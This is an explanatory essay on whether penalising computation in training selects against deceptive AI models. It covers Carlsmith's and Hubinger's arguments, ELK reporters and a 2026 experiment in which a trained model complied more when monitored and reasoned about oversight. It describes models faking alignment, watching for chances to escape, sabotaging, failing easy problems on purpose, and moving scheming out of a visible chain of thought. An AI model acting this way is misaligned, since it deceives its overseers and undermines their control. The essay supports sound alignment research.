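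Whether a speed penalty selects against deceptive models depends heavily on its form. Suppose the honest model's rule takes 50 more bits to specify than the deceptive model's goal, and the honest model takes 10,000 steps while the slow deceptive one takes 10,010. The Kt penalty described earlier counts only the logarithm of the time, so the ten extra steps add about 0.0014 bits, and the deceptive model still has the lower total by almost 50 bits. If every step instead added 6 bits, the ten extra steps would add 60 bits, and the honest model would have the lower total. A fixed penalty per step, as in networks with halting gates, therefore supports the argument much better than the classical speed priors do.

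The post argues that storing a fact usually takes less computation than rederiving it, because a search has to consider several wrong candidates before finding the right one. It mentions that chess programs have kept improving on a fixed amount of computing power, which suggests that stored knowledge can replace a lot of search. But it calls this intuition vague and includes a request for evidence.

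Even a well-chosen exchange rate would leave two problems. First, a model might pick up the wrong goal early in training, before it knows it is in training, and later protect that goal by behaving well. The post covers only deception that training favours among finished models, so it leaves this case out. Second, the post's "honest" model may have a goal that matches the task in training but not elsewhere. In the comments, the post's author accepts that a model trained to guard a diamond, with cameras as the only check, might learn to fool the cameras, and that the argument doesn't apply to this.

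### Spare time on easy inputs

A limit on worst-case time leaves unused steps on easy inputs. A deceptive model could use those steps to think about its own goals. A penalty on average time would discourage this.

The worst-case limit does exclude a model that has to decide on every input whether to behave well, because the hardest inputs leave no steps for that decision. A deceptive model can stay within the limit only if it does the hardest tasks well without first deciding whether to.

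*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* proposes a training scheme that sets a worst-case limit on computation. Developers first train the network with only a few passes allowed per input, then raise the limit only until it performs well. Any deceptive model has to do what the honest one does and more, so the honest model should be the first to fit within the limit. However, each increase adds a whole pass. If a 50-layer network needs 2.1 passes, developers will have to allow three, which leaves 45 layers to spare. Developers could set an average-case penalty with halting gates or early exits, or by training a second model to predict how many passes each input needs.

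### Ten steps in ten thousand

Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes three kinds of extra reasoning a deceptive model might do. It has to decide to perform well in training, which he thinks is fairly easy. It also has to keep checking whether it could now escape human control, which he expects to be harder if developers monitor it closely and stage fake opportunities to escape. Finally, it may try to sabotage its developers' work before it escapes. This takes the most reasoning, but a model can be deceptive without it.

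He then makes a rough estimate for the first kind. He supposes a network has 1,000 layers and performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps per pass. If deciding to perform well takes ten steps, and the model doesn't start on the task until it has decided, the decision uses about 0.1% of the computation, but the deceptive model can have a simpler goal. Carlsmith assumes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a million parameters in a trillion-parameter model, or 0.0001%. He thinks it would be strange for a 0.0001% saving in parameters to outweigh a 0.1% saving in computation.

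These percentages are in different units, so comparing them directly tells us little. One way to convert them is to count operations. A trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters does about 2 trillion operations per token. The deceptive model's ten extra steps waste about 2 billion operations if the whole network waits for them, while the honest model's million extra parameters add about 2 million. By this measure, the honest model's overhead is 1,000 times smaller. Kt cost favours the deceptive model instead, because the million parameters take millions of bits to describe and the extra time again adds only about 0.0014 bits.

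Carlsmith acknowledges that the model might do some of this reasoning in parallel with the task. If the reasoning used only a thousandth of the network's width while the rest worked on the task, it would take about 2 million operations, the same as the more complicated goal, and the honest model would lose its advantage.

The estimate could also be too low, because a step of reasoning might take a whole layer rather than one of the ten or so serial steps inside it. Ten layers would be 1% of the depth of Carlsmith's network and 16% of the depth of Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers.

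A deceptive model's extra reasoning affects ordinary training only if it takes up layers or neurons that the task needs. Carlsmith says training may be too imprecise to select against a difference of 0.1%, which could easily matter less than how much written reasoning a model is allowed or when developers stop training. His best guess is still that the disadvantage of extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, but he doesn't find the argument very strong.

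### Remembering the conclusion

A deceptive model might not need to repeat its reasoning. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger objects that it could store the conclusion that it should do well on the task, so the only extra computation would be looking that conclusion up. A language model that writes a chain of thought can do this within a single answer. If it uses 50 tokens of a 10,000-token chain (0.5%) to decide to behave well, it can use that decision for all the later tokens.

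Carlsmith replies that if the conclusion is stored in the weights, it takes up parameters, just as a more complicated goal would, so the deceptive model loses some or all of its advantage in simplicity. Training might even keep the stored conclusion, which produces the good behaviour, and remove the goal that led to it, leaving a model that is no longer deceptive. A deceptive model would also still have to check whether it was time to act on its own goal, and it can't store that answer in advance.

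This reply is weaker for models with a memory outside their weights. A model that can keep notes between tasks could work out a plan once and reuse it many times, without adding any parameters. The 2022 post accepts that a speed penalty may then have no effect, and suggests that developers avoid this kind of memory. A commenter suggests penalising thinking time per move or per word instead. This would still penalise the model while it plans, but would not reduce the benefit of reusing the plan.

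### Fast searches for simple algorithms

Hubinger raises a deeper objection in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). Some tasks require learning from the input, such as classifying pictures when given labelled examples. With enough of these tasks, a table of ready-made answers becomes larger than an algorithm that learns from the examples. The smallest circuit may therefore search for a suitable algorithm and then run it, and even a fast search may find a slow algorithm.

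For example, suppose the circuit tries out programs in order of length and running time, as in the search behind the Kt cost. Finding a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps takes about 2²⁰ × 1,000 steps, or 1 billion. Finding a 30-bit program that runs for only 10 steps takes about 11 billion. Unless the circuit runs the program at least 10 million times or so, it saves time overall by choosing the slower, simpler one. If simple programs are more likely to be deceptive, a preference for speed in the outer circuit makes it more likely that the program inside it is deceptive.

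Hubinger's formal result assumes a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and then follows it. If the search finds a deceptive policy on even one of these tasks, then there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. The proof combines all the tasks into one, with a starting point drawn at random from any of them. The combined task has the same smallest circuit, which still sometimes finds the deceptive policy.

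A commenter points out that the proof never uses the assumption about search or any property of deception. It would work for any other behaviour, and it shows only that asking about a set of tasks is equivalent to asking about one. The case for deception therefore depends on whether the smallest circuits search. Another commenter doubts that they do, because the reasoning that rules out needless deception should also rule out needless search. If a good policy exists, a circuit could have it built in. Hubinger replies that some sets of tasks are too varied for that. One example is finding the minimum of any convex function, where he expects something like gradient descent to be fastest.

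Both may be right about different tasks. Trained transformers fit formulas to examples in their prompts, as described earlier, but a list of 20 coefficients can't encode a secret goal. The objection applies only to networks whose internal search covers programs complicated enough to plan. Hubinger also accepts that simplicity priors may have the same problem, since the simplest search might not use the same standard of simplicity as the process that selected it. A preference for speed would avoid the problem if the inner search also looked for the smallest circuits, but he leaves open how to make it do so.

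### The cost in capability

Penalising computation heavily may make models too weak to be useful. *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of a later argument by Hubinger, accepts that deceptive models are slower than honest ones but concludes that developers who penalised computation couldn't compete with those who didn't. Carlsmith says some ways of favouring speed are close to using less capable models, which would also reduce deception.

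Developers already penalise long chains of thought to save money, and their results give some idea of how a preference for speed affects accuracy. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that accuracy collapses if the penalty pushes answers below the length that the model needs. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) describes a penalty that is strong for easy problems and weak for hard ones. This looks promising for selecting against deception, because a deceptive model would have time to spare on easy problems. But if the penalty depends on how often the model succeeds, a deceptive model could fail some easy problems on purpose to get more time.

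A penalty on written tokens also rewards a model for moving steps out of its text and into its forward passes, where ten steps of scheming could well fit.

### Reporting what the model knows

A preference for speed might also help developers get truthful answers from an AI system that knows more than they do. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show, and another, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer. Friedl (2026) later defined the problem formally, using diagrams of cause and effect.

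Two different kinds of reporter would do well in training. A direct translator finds what the predictor has computed about the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing picture of it in front of the camera, the translator answers that the diamond has gone, and the simulator answers that it is still there. The simulator needn't have any long-term goals, so it is a different problem from a deceptive model.

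Christiano, Cotra and Xu suggest penalising the reporter's computation. They represent a person's understanding of the world as a network of variables linked by probabilities. The simulator has to work through this whole network to answer a single question, while the translator might only have to look up a few values. But the predictor has its own network, which could be much larger. If it has 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to combine so many of them that the simulator would be faster.

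The translator could still win if the simulator's work also grows. No one can make every inference about the real world perfectly, so the simulator gets closer to a person's best judgement the longer it computes, while the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. This helps only if the training questions are hard enough for extra inference to improve the answers. Some hard questions don't help, such as those about an encrypted message that neither reporter could read. Switching to the translator must also save more time than any other change to the simulator. Christiano, Cotra and Xu couldn't rule out a set of training questions that meets these conditions, and found the approach more hopeful than their earlier ideas.

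In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger is more doubtful. A strong enough penalty on time would favour a lookup table over both reporters, so developers would have to penalise complexity too. A translator for a very large predictor could be so complicated that the complexity penalty would cancel out its speed advantage.

A related idea is to penalise the reporter for answering late. If the predictor works through events in order, it computes a theft before it computes the rest of the video. The translator can answer at that point, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the video will contain any clues. Christiano, Cotra and Xu found a case in which this fails. Suppose a thief tampers with the camera first, and will steal the diamond only if nobody could ever notice. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond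 is safe, but whether the thief will take it is still undetermined. A reporter that answers as early as possible will say that the diamond is safe.

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published their work, offered prizes for better proposals and received 197. Its *ELK prize results* describes several that fail if simulating a person is both simpler and faster than translating. Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's state, but a simulator could satisfy this by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that fit the video. If simulating is faster than translating, a penalty on computation would favour the simulator.

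### Has anyone tested it?

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a penalty on computation makes training less likely to produce deceptive models. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as an open question which choices of optimiser or architecture most bias training towards helpful or deceptive behaviour.

Experiments give mixed results on whether models deceive less when they reason less. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) tested language models on moral dilemmas in which honesty had a downside, and found that they were more honest when they reasoned first, and more so the longer they reasoned. But *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (2025) cites studies in which reasoning models were better at misleading people than models that answered directly. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language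 Models* (2026) tells models to answer untruthfully to study how much reasoning lying takes. None of these situations is much like the one in the speed argument. A deceptive model in training mostly gives correct answers, so it has no false story to keep consistent, and its extra work is deciding to give those answers.

The closest experiment is by Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*. They trained Kimi K2.6 to have the goal of helping as many people as possible over time, and to treat rules as a means to that end. They then used reinforcement learning in three settings where company policy conflicted with this goal. In one, the model had to sell customers a paid plan when the free one met their needs. Every training episode was monitored, and the reward depended only on the quality of the work and compliance with the policy.

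Before reinforcement learning, the model complied with the policy 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored than when not. Afterwards, the gap was 43 to 95 points. When the trained model complied under monitoring, its chain of thought contained strategic reasoning about oversight in 92% to 100% of cases. A control model without the implanted traits showed no such gap in two of the settings, and in the third its behaviour came from following the policy rather than reasoning about oversight.

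Always complying would have earned the same reward without any reasoning about oversight, yet training increased that reasoning. This is some evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't remove deceptive reasoning just because it is unnecessary. But the runs lasted only 20 training steps, and the researchers chose traits because they might lead to scheming. The reward also didn't penalize token use, so the experiment doesn't show what a speed penalty would do.

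Researchers could repeat these runs with such a penalty and measure the gap again. If the model wrote less about oversight and also began to follow the policy when nobody was watching, the penalty would have worked as its supporters hope. If it wrote less about oversight but the gap stayed the same, the model would still be scheming, and its chain of thought would no longer reveal it.
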